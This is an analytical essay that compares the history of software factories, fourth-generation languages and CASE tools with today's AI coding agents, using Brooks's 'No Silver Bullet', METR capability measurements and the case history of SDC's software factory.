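# What software factories, CASE tools and 4GLs predict about autonomous coding agents

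## The earlier movements and today's coding agents

Since the late 1960s, companies and researchers have tried several times to move much of the programming work from people to tools. Software factories were organisations that built programs with standard tools, procedures and divisions of labour. Fourth-generation languages (4GLs) were high-level languages for narrow fields, usually databases and reports, in which users mostly stated what they wanted rather than how to compute it. Computer-aided software engineering (CASE) tools supported analysis and design, often with diagrams, and sometimes generated code from them. Each of the three raised high hopes at some point between 1968 and the mid-1990s and delivered less than its promoters had promised.

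The current attempt is the coding agent, an AI system that reads a codebase (the source files behind a program), writes and runs code, reads the results and repeats until it marks the task as done. Whether the earlier disappointments are a guide to coding agents depends on why they happened, which people still disagree about.

### Basic terms, with one example

A specification is a statement of what software must do, written as ordinary sentences, diagrams, examples, tests or formulas in logic. Specification ambiguity occurs when a specification permits several different programs and the user would not accept them all. Suppose a manager at an online shop writes, "Customers can cancel an order before it ships," and a customer tries to cancel an order of two parcels after one has left the warehouse. A program that refuses to cancel the order arguably fits the sentence, and so does a program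 that cancels the remaining parcel, but the manager may well accept only one of them.

Verification means any check that code does what it should, whether by tests, proof, another agent or a human reader. A test of the new feature might place an order, cancel it and compare the refund with the price paid. The test oracle is whatever determines whether the refund is right. In this test it is a figure that a programmer typed in, but it can also be a trusted older program or a person looking at the screen. If the programmer wrongly assumed that gift card money should be refunded to the customer's bank card, the test will probably contain the same assumption, and the faulty code will pass.

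When the code seems ready, its author submits a pull request (PR), a proposed change to the shared codebase. In code review, someone other than the author reads the change before anyone merges it. A reviewer might notice that a customer can collect two refunds by pressing "cancel" twice, a bug no test caught because nobody had thought of that case.

### From factories to models, 1968 to the 2000s

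*The Software Factory* (Cusumano, 1992) traces the factory idea to two starting points, both in 1968. R.W. Bemer, an engineer at General Electric, wanted to reduce the variation in productivity between programmers. He urged the company to build a computer-based environment in which programmers would write and check all their programs. It would include compilers, simulators, accumulated test cases and automatic flow-charters, and it would keep cost records that managers could use to estimate the next project. The plan lapsed at General Electric after the company left the computer business in 1970, but programmers now expect to find much of what he listed on a laptop.

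At a NATO conference on software engineering, M.D. McIlroy of AT&T instead proposed facilities that would mass-produce families of program parts, which programmers could then assemble into tailored programs on different computers. Listeners were doubtful because it seemed too hard to write parts that were efficient and reliable in every kind of system, software depended heavily on the particular hardware, and nobody knew how to catalogue the parts so that a programmer could find the right one. Companies still tried software factories, Hitachi from 1969 and System Development Corporation in California from the mid-1970s.

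Unlike Bemer and McIlroy, James Martin proposed to do without programmers, at least for a large class of business programs. Martin, a British consultant who had worked at IBM, became the best-known promoter of 4GLs with a book from the early 1980s called *Application Development Without Programmers*. His main argument was that the number of computers was growing much faster than the number of programmers, so the people who used the computers would have to create many of the applications themselves. Products such as FOCUS and RAMIS II let users query a database and lay out a report without learning COBOL, the standard business language of the time.

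*Guide to the Selection and Use of Fourth Generation Languages* (Gray, 1986), written for the US National Bureau of Standards, illustrates the appeal of 4GLs with a program that prints the names and addresses of customers within a range of zip codes. In an invented 4GL the program takes three lines: use the customer file, find the zip codes, print the fields. In BASIC it takes 19, most of which open and close the file, loop through the records and handle errors. The 4GL version is shorter because the language's designers had already decided such things as what happens when the file is missing and how the output looks on the screen. Those decisions suit nearly everyone who needs a customer list. But most of the work in the shop's cancellation feature is in the shop's own refund rules, which no designer could have built into the language.

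By 1986 vendors were selling hundreds of products as 4GLs, and writers on data processing were calling them saviours. Gray found that they "have not proved to be the panacea" and listed concerns about heavy hardware use, the lack of standards for moving programs between products, thin support, and whether a given 4GL suited the job. Gray still advised using one where it did.

CASE shifted the effort from code to design. Butler Cox, a London consultancy, traced the idea in *Computer-Aided Software Engineering (CASE)* (1988) to code generators of the early 1970s, which turned decision tables into programs. The first products to carry the CASE name appeared in 1984. They were programs for drawing the diagrams that analysts already made by hand, and later versions could check whether related diagrams contradicted each other. By the late 1980s vendors were connecting these drawing programs to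 code generators through a central dictionary of an organisation's data. Martin was also involved in CASE through James Martin Associates, which sold the Information Engineering Facility, developed by Texas Instruments. For the shop, an analyst would draw an order passing from "placed" to "shipped" or "cancelled", and the generator would turn the drawing into programs and database tables.

Butler Cox thought the reality of CASE was "much more modest" than the media coverage, which presented it as the answer to long-standing problems in application development. Most of the tools automated design techniques that had been in use for some time. They generated only part of the code and did little for existing systems built without them. No product fully covered the life of a system from planning to maintenance. Even so, about 25 per cent of the organisations in the consultancy's survey were using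 CASE tools, and a further 65 per cent were introducing them or intended to by 1990.

Model-driven development took over the idea in the 2000s, using tools to generate code from formal models of a system. In 2001 the Object Management Group, an industry standards body, launched its Model Driven Architecture. Developers would describe a system in platform-independent diagrams, and tools would translate these first into a platform-specific model and then into code. Jack Greenfield and Keith Short of Microsoft doubted that one general diagram language could serve for everything. Their 2004 book *Software Factories*, written with two colleagues, proposed a separate factory for each family of similar products. Each factory would have its own small language, a framework containing the family's common features, and generators for much of the rest. This combined McIlroy's stock of parts with the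 narrow scope that had made 4GLs work. A factory for online shops, for example, would come with orders, payments and cancellations, and developers would specify only what was specific to their shop.

### How a coding agent works

A 4GL or a CASE generator needed its input in a notation with fixed rules. A coding agent accepts the manager's sentence as it stands. At its centre is a large language model (LLM), a system trained on vast quantities of text and code that can produce both. Wang, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *AI Agentic Programming*, describe the usual design as a loop around such a model. For the cancellation feature it would run roughly like this:

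1. The agent receives the request together with material from the workspace, such as summaries of the files.
2. The LLM breaks the task into smaller goals: find where the code stores the status of an order, add a cancel function, issue the refund, write tests.
3. To act, the LLM asks for a tool. The program around it opens or edits a file, or runs a command, and feeds the output back to the LLM as text.
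4. The agent writes the feature and its tests, then runs the tests. Say one fails because an order without a recorded payment crashes the refund function. The error message goes back to the LLM, which changes the function, and the tests run again.
5. The loop continues until the tests pass or the agent reaches some other stopping condition. The agent then writes the documentation and prepares a pull request.

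Steps 3 and 4 set agents apart both from CASE generators and from the AI tools of a few years ago, which produced code in one go and left the user to find out whether it ran. Agents can correct mistakes that their tools report. They are also less predictable than CASE generators, which applied fixed rules, so the same diagram always produced the same program. An LLM generates its output probabilistically and may answer the same request differently each time.

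In the worked example that Wang and colleagues give, the agent writes the tests that determine when it stops. This is efficient, but if the agent has taken "before it ships" to mean "before any parcel ships", its code and tests will both follow that interpretation, and nothing inside the loop will reveal that the manager meant something else. A person who reads the pull request may catch the mistake. Some teams, including StrongDM's, have stopped having people review pull requests and have revived the name "software factory" for a set-up in which agents build software from specifications.

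### What agents can do at the end of 2026

The most familiar measure of agents' ability comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled professionals attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR records how long they take. Agents then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve that relates an agent's chance of success to the human time t. In its simplest form the curve is

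p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance is one half, and h is the agent's 50% time horizon. It measures the difficulty of tasks, and agents usually finish the ones they can do several times faster than people. Nor does it mean a coin-flip on every task of that length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes; on tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours it always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

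In March 2025 the best models could complete tasks that take a person about an hour. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added a new set of tasks that should take people far longer than the old ones. Recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), and the length of task that the best models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried the same tasks.

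The trend in time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. Most of the human times in the new set are estimates, as Faisal points out. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in human times through METR's analysis and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10 per cent. However, a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) studied 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30, but that difficulty rises steadily beyond that. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases, so the recent gains are more impressive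 than the earlier ones.

For a comparison with CASE and 4GLs, the kind of task matters more than these corrections. METR designs its standard tasks to be self-contained, well specified and checkable by a program. That is sensible for measurement, but it removes most of the ambiguity and much of the checking that an ordinary project involves. METR compares its human times to those of a new hire or freelancer without the regular staff's background knowledge. It also reports that agents do substantially worse when their work is scored as a whole instead of only on what an algorithm can test.

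The November update added some tasks that call for judgment, including designing new evaluations of AI. METR's staff considered none of the resulting evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Still, newer models such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 scored "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier had been clearly below it.

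Everyday work shows a similar gap. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers coding agents' work inside the company. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimates that agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without human help in October, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The estimated rate was 79 per cent for monitoring training runs but 25 per cent for writing the code that serves a finished model to users. Agents can thus finish week-long tasks in METR's set, yet they complete fewer than half of the delegated tasks that would take a person a few hours. The investor Ramez Naam, whose calculations Faisal reports, thinks the gap is growing and estimates it at a factor of 33 to 41 when the standard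 is 80 per cent success. Agents are improving quickly on both kinds of work but remain much weaker on the kind that employers mostly pay programmers to do.

### What would count as a repeat

"Underdelivered" here means that a tool fell short of its promoters' claims, even if it brought real gains. 4GL users wrote three lines instead of 19 for every report, but businesses went on hiring programmers. Agents could likewise halve the cost of writing code and still underdeliver if their sellers had promised software without programmers.

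An old failure predicts a new one only if its cause is still present. Part of what stood in the way of McIlroy's reusable parts was that software depended so heavily on one make of machine. That dependence has since weakened a great deal, and programmers now download other people's components as a matter of routine. Anyone who had concluded in 1970 that reuse could never work would have been wrong, however accurate their account of the first attempts. So the causes need separate examination, and there are six main candidates:

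- Specification ambiguity: nobody had stated what the software should do precisely enough for a tool to build the right program.
- A verification bottleneck: tools produced code faster than anyone could adequately check it.
- The small share of coding in total cost: writing code took up only part of a project's effort, so even free code would have left most of the bill.
- A coverage limit: each tool handled a bounded range of problems well, and beyond it users had to return to ordinary programming.
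- Drift: developers changed the generated code without changing the model or specification behind it, or the reverse, and the two matched less and less.
- Organisational resistance: managers and programmers would not change how they worked, or would not hand their projects over to a shared tool or facility.

Ambiguity in a specification can create extra work in verification. If a manager never decided what should happen to a half-shipped order, a tester has no correct result to check the software against.

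## Theoretical arguments about the limits of automated programming

While vendors were selling the first CASE tools, several computer scientists argued that even much better tools could not do what their promoters hoped. They thought the hard part of programming was working out what the program should do, and a tool that needed a finished specification could help only after most of that work was done. They were not considering coding agents, so some of their premises may have been true in 1986 but no longer be true.

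### Essential and accidental difficulty

*No Silver Bullet* (Brooks, 1986) divides the difficulties of software into essential and accidental. Essential difficulties lie in the program's concepts, which are its data, its rules and how they interlock, whatever the programming language. Accidental difficulties come from turning those concepts into something a machine can run, and include awkward languages, scarce memory and long waits for a test run. Brooks took "accidental" from Aristotle and used it to mean incidental. For the online shop, the rule for half-shipped orders and its effects on refunds and stock are essential, while the syntax of the refund function is accidental.

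Brooks gave four reasons why the essential part stays hard:

- Complexity: programmers merge similar parts into one, so a bigger program has more *different* parts, which interact.
- Conformity: software has to fit arbitrary outside systems. The shop's refunds must follow the payment company's format, however odd it is.
- Changeability: people find new uses for successful software, and it outlives the machines it was written for.
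- Invisibility: software has no natural shape to draw. Diagrams of its data flow, its order of execution and its dependencies all look different, and none shows the whole.

The point about invisibility was bad news for CASE, which relied on diagrams.

Brooks argued that past tools had mostly removed accidental difficulties. Most observers estimated that high-level languages had made programmers at least five times as productive, because programmers no longer had to think about registers and branches. But such gains end once the accidental difficulties are gone, so he predicted that no single development would bring a tenfold improvement in productivity, reliability or simplicity within ten years. Removing every accidental difficulty would give less than a tenfold gain if these difficulties take up less than nine tenths of the effort, because more than a tenth of the effort would remain.

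This arithmetic doesn't establish how large the accidental share is. Brooks (1995), in *"No Silver Bullet" Refired*, called that a question of fact that measurement could settle. He offered only the opinion that the share was "about half or less", and noted that no critic had put it as high as nine tenths. If it is half, perfect tools would at most double productivity.

### What free code would save

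The same reasoning gives a general formula. Let f be the share of the work that a tool speeds up, and s the factor by which it speeds that share up. If the whole job used to take one unit of time, it now takes (1 − f) for the untouched part plus f/s for the rest, so

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

When the tool makes its share of the work free, f/s falls to zero and the speed-up is 1/(1 − f).

The manager of the software factory at System Development Corporation (SDC) put design at about 40 per cent of cost and testing at about another 40, which leaves about 20 for coding. With those shares, a tool that writes code ten times faster speeds up the project by a factor of 1.22, and one that writes code instantly speeds it up by only 1.25. The table shows other cases, with the original effort set at 100.

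| Change | Design | Coding | Testing | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 20 | 40 | 100 | 1 |
| Coding is free | 40 | 0 | 40 | 80 | 1.25 |
| Coding and testing are free | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 2.5 |
| Coding, testing and half of design are free | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 5 |
| Coding, testing and three quarters of design are free | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Coding is free, but testing grows by half | 40 | 0 | 60 | 100 | 1 |

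The result does not depend much on SDC's figures. In *Estimating Software Costs*, Jones (2007) used 30 per cent for coding and 35 per cent for testing as typical shares, with the rest going to requirements, design, installation and training. With these shares, eliminating coding would give a speed-up of 1.43, and eliminating both coding and testing would give 2.86.

Coding is only a rough measure of Brooks's accidental share, because programmers do some essential work as they code, such as deciding what to do about a missing payment record, and some testing is accidental work, such as tracking down a memory error. Still, the table shows why it matters so much whether agents do design, which includes decisions such as how to store cancelled orders. If agents took over half the design as well as all the coding and testing, projects would run five times faster. For a tenfold gain, they would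 have to take over three quarters of the design.

The formula assumes that the work left unautomated stays the same size, but people may well need longer to check code they did not write. The bottom row shows that if eliminating the coding effort raised the testing effort from 40 to 60, total effort would not fall.

### Replies to Brooks

In 1992, the Israeli computer scientist David Harel published what Brooks considered the most careful answer to his essay. Harel objected that Brooks had drawn too sharp a line between essence and accident, had judged each tool in isolation, and had allowed only ten years for progress. He also imagined the same essay appearing in 1952, when programmers struggled with programs of one or two hundred lines. The same argument against any great improvement would have applied then, yet programmers got about ten times better at such tasks over the next 25 years.

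Brooks answered that nobody in 1952 could have believed that accidental difficulties were a minor part of the work, and that programs were already larger than Harel supposed. He seems to be right about 1952. But he defended the ten-year limit partly by arguing that people predict badly beyond a decade. His forecast expired in 1996 by that standard, and only the arithmetic still applies to agents.

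Brooks assessed the tools one at a time because their promoters had sold them that way, each with extravagant claims. Harel's objection to treating them in isolation is stronger now, because a coding agent does coding, testing and some design, a larger share of the work than any tool on Brooks's list addressed.

Harel also believed that good visual languages improve engineers' thinking, which would mean that they address the essential difficulty of software. In *From Play-In Scenarios to Code*, Harel (2001) reported that later research supported his optimism, and he proposed a way to turn user-friendly scenarios of the desired behaviour into a full model of the system and then into a running program. This would make requirements easier to express, but a shop manager would still have to think of the scenario with two parcels.

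The programmer Dan Luu rejected the distinction in *Against essential and accidental complexity*, written around 2020. He argued that nobody can put a bound on the accidental share, because people do not attempt tasks that current tools make too laborious. He described searching an enormous store of data about his employer's software, with queries that used about a year of processor time and finished in minutes. Nobody in 1986 would have considered such a job, and Luu doubted that even 1 per cent of the complexity he dealt with was essential. He also pointed to gains that Brooks had missed, such as better version control. The 5,000 people working on Windows 2000 could merge at most about 100 changes a day, largely because their version control system could not handle separate branches of the code.

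Luu argues persuasively that the accidental share is neither fixed nor known. But in his examples, the programmer seems to have been the main customer, so deciding what to build took hardly any time. At the shop, the manager, warehouse staff and accountants would all have to agree on what "cancel" means. The essential share probably varies widely between jobs, and agents should save the most effort where one person wants the result and can tell whether it is right.

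### When a specification is already a program

Parnas (1985), in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, explained in eight short essays why he had resigned from a panel advising on software for the planned US missile shield. One essay is about "automatic programming", in which a person writes a specification and the computer finds the program. The oldest paper Parnas knew of on the subject was by Saul Gorn in the 1940s, when programmers punched holes in paper tape. Gorn's system, which programmers would now call an assembler, would let them write a short code such as CLA and have the machine punch the holes. People later used the term "automatic programming" for FORTRAN and ALGOL, and Parnas concluded that it had always been "a euphemism for programming with a higher-level language".

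He then argued that writing a specification that describes an algorithm is programming. If the specification describes only the desired result, the program that the computer finds will usually be far too inefficient. People also make mistakes in specifications of this second kind. Reliability was a worse problem for the missile shield, because nobody had enough information about enemy weapons and decoys to write a trustworthy specification.

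Dijkstra (1979), in *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*, expected programming in ordinary language to be harder than programming in a formal notation. He argued that changing the interface can add work for both the user and the machine, whereas people had assumed that the user would do less if the machine did more of the work of communicating. Formal notation has a few simple rules, which exclude many kinds of nonsense that people can hardly avoid in their native language. His evidence came from the history of mathematics, which he said stalled while the Greeks practised it in words and pictures, and advanced rapidly once Vieta, Descartes and Leibniz had designed symbols for it.

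The cancellation rule partly supports Dijkstra's argument. A form with separate boxes for "nothing has shipped" and "some parcels have shipped" would have forced the manager to make the choice that the sentence hid. But formal notation doesn't prevent someone from clearly stating the wrong rule, and a COBOL program can refund the wrong amount without an error message. Dijkstra gave good reasons for ending up with something precise, but weaker reasons for starting with it.

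In *Approaches to Automatic Programming*, Rich and Waters (1992) restated a set of myths they had first published in 1988. They began with what they called the "cocktail party" description of the field, in which a user who knows nothing about programming writes a brief requirement and a system that knows nothing about the user's business turns it into an efficient program. This would work only if the requirement were complete, so that any program that satisfied it would be acceptable.

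They used a cash machine to show why a requirement can't be both short and complete. It is easy to write that the customer inserts a card, enters a password, picks an account and chooses an amount. That description leaves out the layout of every screen, where the bank keeps the passwords, how it protects them from its own staff, and how fast the machine must respond. A complete requirement would also list every error that could occur in the customer's input, the machine, the phone lines and the central computer, and what to do about each. Anyone who has written all this down has already done much of the work of programming.

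### Filling gaps sensibly

Rich and Waters did not conclude that automation was hopeless, because human programmers never receive a complete requirement either. Programmers manage because they know something about the business and make a good-faith effort to meet the customer's needs, and an automatic system would have to do the same.

This takes more than programming knowledge. In their example of a company that needs a new accounting system, a manager makes a vague request, an accounting expert turns it into a detailed requirement, a systems analyst turns that into a specification, and a programmer writes the code. Someone who knows nothing about accounting never talks to someone who knows nothing about programming. A coding agent that works directly from the manager's request therefore has to do the work of the accounting expert and the analyst as well as the programmer.

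Knowledge can fill some gaps in a description but not others. A smaller example in the paper is a function that reads a piece of text and returns the value of the octal (base-8) number in it, or −1 if there isn't one. The English description does not mention negative numbers, but a sensible programmer will exclude them, because otherwise −1 might mean either "minus one" or "no number here". The description also doesn't say what should happen when a number is too big for the machine to store, and a programmer can't infer the answer from it. The paper's sample program lets the number overflow.

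Both sorts of gap occur at the shop. An agent can work out that a customer who presses "cancel" twice should get only one refund, because no shop wants to pay two. For the half-shipped order, the agent can learn only what shops often do from its knowledge of retail. This shop's policy may be in a file the agent can read, but if the manager has never decided on one, the agent has to ask or guess.

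Robert Balzer of the University of Southern California had been working on loosely worded specifications since at least *Imprecise Program Specification* (Balzer, 1975). By the 1980s he and others had a programme for building software from specifications, which they set out for the US Air Force in *Report on a Knowledge-Based Software Assistant* (Green, Luckham, Balzer and colleagues, 1983). People would write a formal specification, and software would help them turn it into efficient code through a series of recorded steps. To change the program, they would change the specification and derive the code again, never patching the code itself.

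This would have dealt with drift. It also offered an answer to Parnas on efficiency, because people could guide the steps that made the program fast. But someone had to write the formal specification and read it afterwards, which was evidently not easy. HOPL, an online encyclopaedia of programming languages, lists related reports on a "behavior explainer" for the specification language Gist and on an inference engine to help people understand specifications.

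### Why almost nobody reads a compiler's output

Parnas thought automatic programming was only programming in a higher-level language. By that definition, its record is fairly good. Rich and Waters pointed out that "automatic programming" was a fair name for assemblers and compilers when they appeared in the 1950s. They thought Fortran was arguably a greater step than anything since, and it let many scientists use computers without hiring a programmer. Compilers now translate nearly all software into machine code, and outside a few specialised jobs, people run that code without reading it.

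Programmers can trust a compiler's output for two reasons. First, the language definition gives each statement an exact meaning, so if a compiler turns an addition into a subtraction, anyone can show that the compiler is wrong. Second, the same compiler with the same settings produces the same output from the same source. When one user finds a fault, the compiler's makers can fix it for everybody, and years of use by other people are good evidence that the next translation will be right.

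With compilers, programmers stopped checking the translation of their programs. As Harel (2008) emphasised, they still have to test, or preferably verify, that what they told the computer to do has the results they want.

A request in English has no exact meaning, so nobody can prove from the manager's sentence that an agent's handling of a half-shipped order is wrong. The agent's output also varies from run to run. An operator could reduce this variation by freezing the model and fixing its random choices, which would help in reproducing faults. But a small change of wording might still produce a different program, and a misreading would recur every time. The lack of an exact meaning is the more serious problem.

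Some tasks come with an exact definition of correct behavior. When an agent rewrites an old program in a new language, the old program's behavior is that definition, bugs included. A formal specification also defines correct behavior exactly, and a machine-checked proof can show that the code satisfies it. But Brooks noted that even a perfect proof only shows that a program meets its specification, and that much of the work is debugging the specification.

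People also treat a compiler's output differently from an agent's. Programmers edit the source and discard the old machine code whenever they recompile. Teams using agents usually keep the generated code and discard the conversation that produced it, so the next change starts from code that perhaps nobody has read. Under Balzer's programme, people would have maintained the specification instead.

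### Which premises agents weaken

Brooks accepted that automatic programming already worked in a few fields, such as sorting and some differential equations, where problems had few parameters and many known methods of solution, and experts had worked out explicit rules for choosing between them. He found it hard to imagine how this could extend to ordinary software. He was equally doubtful about AI, partly because techniques for recognising speech had little in common with techniques for recognising images. Luu observed that neural networks now recognise both. Language models have since extended program generation to ordinary software without anyone writing rules for each field, so this part of Brooks's argument has failed.

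Rich and Waters's argument rests on a similar premise that has failed. They thought no system could serve end users, cover every field and run without human help at the same time, because it would need to be an expert in everything. Every approach they knew of lacked one of the three. High-level languages did not serve end users, narrow generators did not cover every field, and programmers' assistants needed human help. In these terms, most 4GLs were narrow generators and most CASE tools were assistants. Agents accept plain requests in almost any field, but it is still unclear how much human help they need. Parnas's objection about inefficiency is also much weaker now, because the best models usually match or beat skilled people on METR's optimisation tasks.

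Agents may even help with the essence, by building the quick prototypes that Brooks himself recommended. He believed that clients cannot say precisely what they want until they have tried some versions. An agent can give the shop manager one version that refuses to cancel half-shipped orders and another that cancels the remaining parcel, probably on the same day. Choosing between two working pages is much easier than foreseeing the problem in a document. This only works if someone thinks to build both versions, which is why Rich and Waters wanted automatic systems to explain the assumptions they had added, so that users could correct them.

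Other premises would hold however much the models improved. Someone with authority over the shop has to decide its refund policy, and someone has to check whether the program follows it. The manager may delegate either job to an agent, but then has to accept the result or check it. This work may not decrease as code becomes easier to produce. Rich and Waters expected people to use most of the gains from automation to build programs that were "enormous rather than merely huge", and bigger programs contain more rules for someone to settle and check.

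## Case histories of software factories in the United States and Japan

System Development Corporation (SDC) usually sold its systems at a fixed price, so it lost money whenever the rules for a program took longer to settle than planned. It began in 1956 as an offshoot of the Rand Corporation, writing the programs for SAGE, an American air-defence system. In 1969 it gave up its nonprofit status, and with it a guaranteed stream of government contracts. By 1971 its staff had shrunk from a peak of 4,300 to about 2,000. George Mueller, a former NASA manager, took over that year. He thought SDC could survive by making software with a common, repeatable method, and he registered "The Software Factory" as a trademark.

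In *System Development Corporation*, Cusumano (1988) reconstructed what happened next from interviews with the managers, two articles by the factory's designers and the official company history.

### How SDC's factory worked

Terry Court, who led the research from 1972, and his colleague Harvey Bratman wanted the factory to solve five problems:

- Each project partly reinvented its own way of working, so nobody could predict how long it would take or what it would cost.
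- Managers could not tell how far a project had got until system testing, when mistakes were expensive to fix.
- Requirements were incomplete at the start, people disagreed about what they meant, and customers changed them.
- Good tools existed for coding and debugging, but there were few for design, testing or project control.
- Programmers rarely reused code, although many systems needed similar logic.

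Court's team spent three years on tools. In 1975 Mueller asked Jack Munson, a vice-president from the defence side, to turn the research into something that made money. Munson's group decided that tools were of little use until programmers shared a method for the tools to support. The group stopped building tools for a while and wrote the Software Development Manual, mostly by studying past projects and asking people what had worked. The manual divided a project into six phases, from planning to maintenance, with a review at the end of each. Munson considered the manual the most important part of the factory, followed by the division of labour and then the tools.

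The factory opened in Santa Monica in December 1976 with about 200 programmers. On each project, a program manager at the customer's site worked out the requirements and the overall design, then sent a specification to the factory. There, one group did the detailed design, another wrote the code and a third tested it. The main tool, IMPACT, tracked schedules and which requirement each piece of the program served. Another tool, PATH, helped testers see how thoroughly they had tested a program. Some planned tools never appeared.

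About ten projects went through the factory before it stopped getting new work in 1978. Nobody ordered it to close, and Munson recalled, "You couldn't point to the day it died." Programmers gradually returned to teams at customers' sites.

### What happened to the five problems

Cusumano found that the factory clearly solved only one of the five problems, which was that managers couldn't see how a project was progressing. It also seems to have made projects more predictable. For example, SDC delivered an air-defence system for Morocco in 30 months on a fixed-price contract of $3.5 million.

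The claim that every project did as well is doubtful. Cusumano's 1988 study reported Munson's statement that all of them came in on time and within budget, which the company history supports. His later encyclopaedia entry made an exception for a communications system for the Los Angeles police. The later version is easier to believe, because the specification alone for that system ran a year or more late. Ronald Atchley, who joined the factory in 1977, also remembered that nobody was keeping accurate figures on schedules, productivity or quality when he arrived, although Munson said he had kept careful statistics. Atchley thought quality had improved, but he seriously doubted that the factory had cut costs.

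The result for requirements matters most for coding agents. On an ordinary project, people often start coding while the requirements are still unsettled, and senior managers never notice the gaps. At SDC, the program manager had to hand over a requirements document, so everyone could see what was missing and the factory could allow for it in its plans. But Munson told Cusumano, "We didn't do much better in making requirements more thoroughly determined." In the online shop, a similar document would have listed half-shipped orders as undecided before anyone wrote the refund code. An agent that lists its open questions before it starts could offer much the same benefit, but someone at the shop would still have to answer them.

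SDC's engineers struggled for a long time to specify the Los Angeles police system because they had never built anything like it. Meanwhile, the factory's programmers had nothing to code and few other projects to turn to. Faster programmers would have spent more time idle without delivering the system any sooner. The same would be true of coding agents, although the company would lose less money because idle agents cost much less than idle staff.

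SDC's tools disappointed mainly because its customers used so many kinds of computer. The tools ran on an IBM mainframe, but the government might supply DEC machines for a project and expect SDC to use them. Mueller also stopped paying for tools out of company funds once the factory opened. He expected individual projects to pay instead, but no project had much reason to pay for a tool that would mostly help the next one.

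The same mixture of machines hindered reuse, but it was not the only obstacle. The designers had assumed that dividing programs into neat modules would naturally produce reusable parts. They set up a library, but hardly anyone used it. The police system ran on the same model of computer as an earlier system for transferring funds between banks, and some of the same programmers worked on both, yet they could reuse little of the earlier code. They remembered writing a module but could not find it, or found that it was written for a different database. "It was easier to do it than to go find it," Atchley said. Coding agents can search a large codebase in minutes, so they should make old modules much easier to find. But searching doesn't establish whether a module fits a new customer's rules, which is harder to determine.

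### Why the work stopped arriving

With a permanent factory, SDC also had to pay 200 people whether or not there was work, whereas it was used to hiring programmers for a contract and dismissing them at the end. Military customers wanted their systems by a fixed date, so SDC could not build up a queue of orders to fill the quiet months. Munson proposed that the company either subsidise the factory or charge more for each job to build up a reserve, but it did neither.

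Cusumano doubted that this fully explained the end of the factory, since a company with about 4,000 programmers should have been able to keep 200 of them busy. Much of the work never reached Santa Monica because program managers did not have to send it there. Many preferred to build their own teams at the customer's site, as they always had. Some did not want to lose control of their staff, and others complained about paying for two sets of managers. SDC had tried a similar arrangement in 1958 and dropped it a year later after the managers argued over budgets and schedules.

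Some of the managers had a good reason, besides office politics, to avoid the factory. Its programmers did not always know enough about the application. Munson came to think understanding how a bank or a radar works was almost as important as knowing how to program, because programmers constantly have to supply requirements that nobody has written down. By moving them away from the customer, SDC had made it harder for them to learn those requirements. Rich and Waters made the same point about automatic programming systems, and it applies to an agent that receives a specification with no access to the people who wrote it.

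The programmers also complained. They wanted to follow a system from beginning to end instead of passing on a piece of it, and they disliked the word "factory", which they took as an insult to their profession. Cartoons about it went up on the walls. The objection to the name is probably not relevant to agents, because they don't resist work over what it is called. Managers' reluctance to trust a central facility with their projects is probably more relevant, especially when they will have to answer to the customer for its mistakes.

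### Air defence, over and over

Reuse worked far better when SDC built almost the same system again. Munson told Cusumano what the programs for a series of air-defence systems had cost. SAGE cost more than $100 million and its successor, BUIC, about $30 million. Hughes Aircraft's system for Spain cost about $12 million, and the system SDC's factory built for Morocco cost about $3.5 million. A system for Thailand, still under construction when Munson spoke in 1987, needed almost no new code.

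The Moroccan computers were too different from BUIC's to run the old code, so SDC reused the design, including the equations for how interceptor aircraft move and the database structure. Reusing a design can save more than a tool that writes code quickly, since design and testing made up about four fifths of SDC's costs. The computers in Thailand were compatible with the Moroccan ones, so SDC could reuse nearly the whole program there.

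Reuse cannot explain the entire fall in costs from SAGE to Morocco. Computers and programming languages improved greatly over that period, the figures are rounded, and different companies held the contracts. The saving in Thailand is better evidence because there is little doubt where it came from, but the factory had closed by then, so it isn't strong evidence for the factory. Even in the Moroccan case, Munson gave much of the credit to "reuse of people", meaning that some of the programmers had worked on an earlier air-defence system and already understood the problem.

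A customer who wants a system like one the supplier has already built can also specify most of it by pointing to the earlier one. Thailand, for example, did not have to describe from scratch how an air-defence system should behave. If the Los Angeles police had been able to point to a similar system that SDC had built for another city, the specification would probably have taken much less time.

### Hitachi, Toshiba and NEC

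Hitachi opened its Software Works in 1969, partly because programmers were scarce and partly because customers were complaining about defects. An early attempt to build a stock of reusable components failed because nobody knew how to write components that others could reuse. A single set of procedures did not suit both operating systems and customers' business programs, so Hitachi wrote separate ones. It invested heavily in tools only in the late 1970s, after years of work on its methods. Munson had also concluded that methods should come before tools, but he thought a software factory experiment needed five to seven years, and SDC gave its own less than three.

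Hitachi's delivery record improved quickly. In 1970, over 72 per cent of projects reached the quality assurance department late, according to Cusumano. From 1975 to 1985 the average was about 12 per cent.

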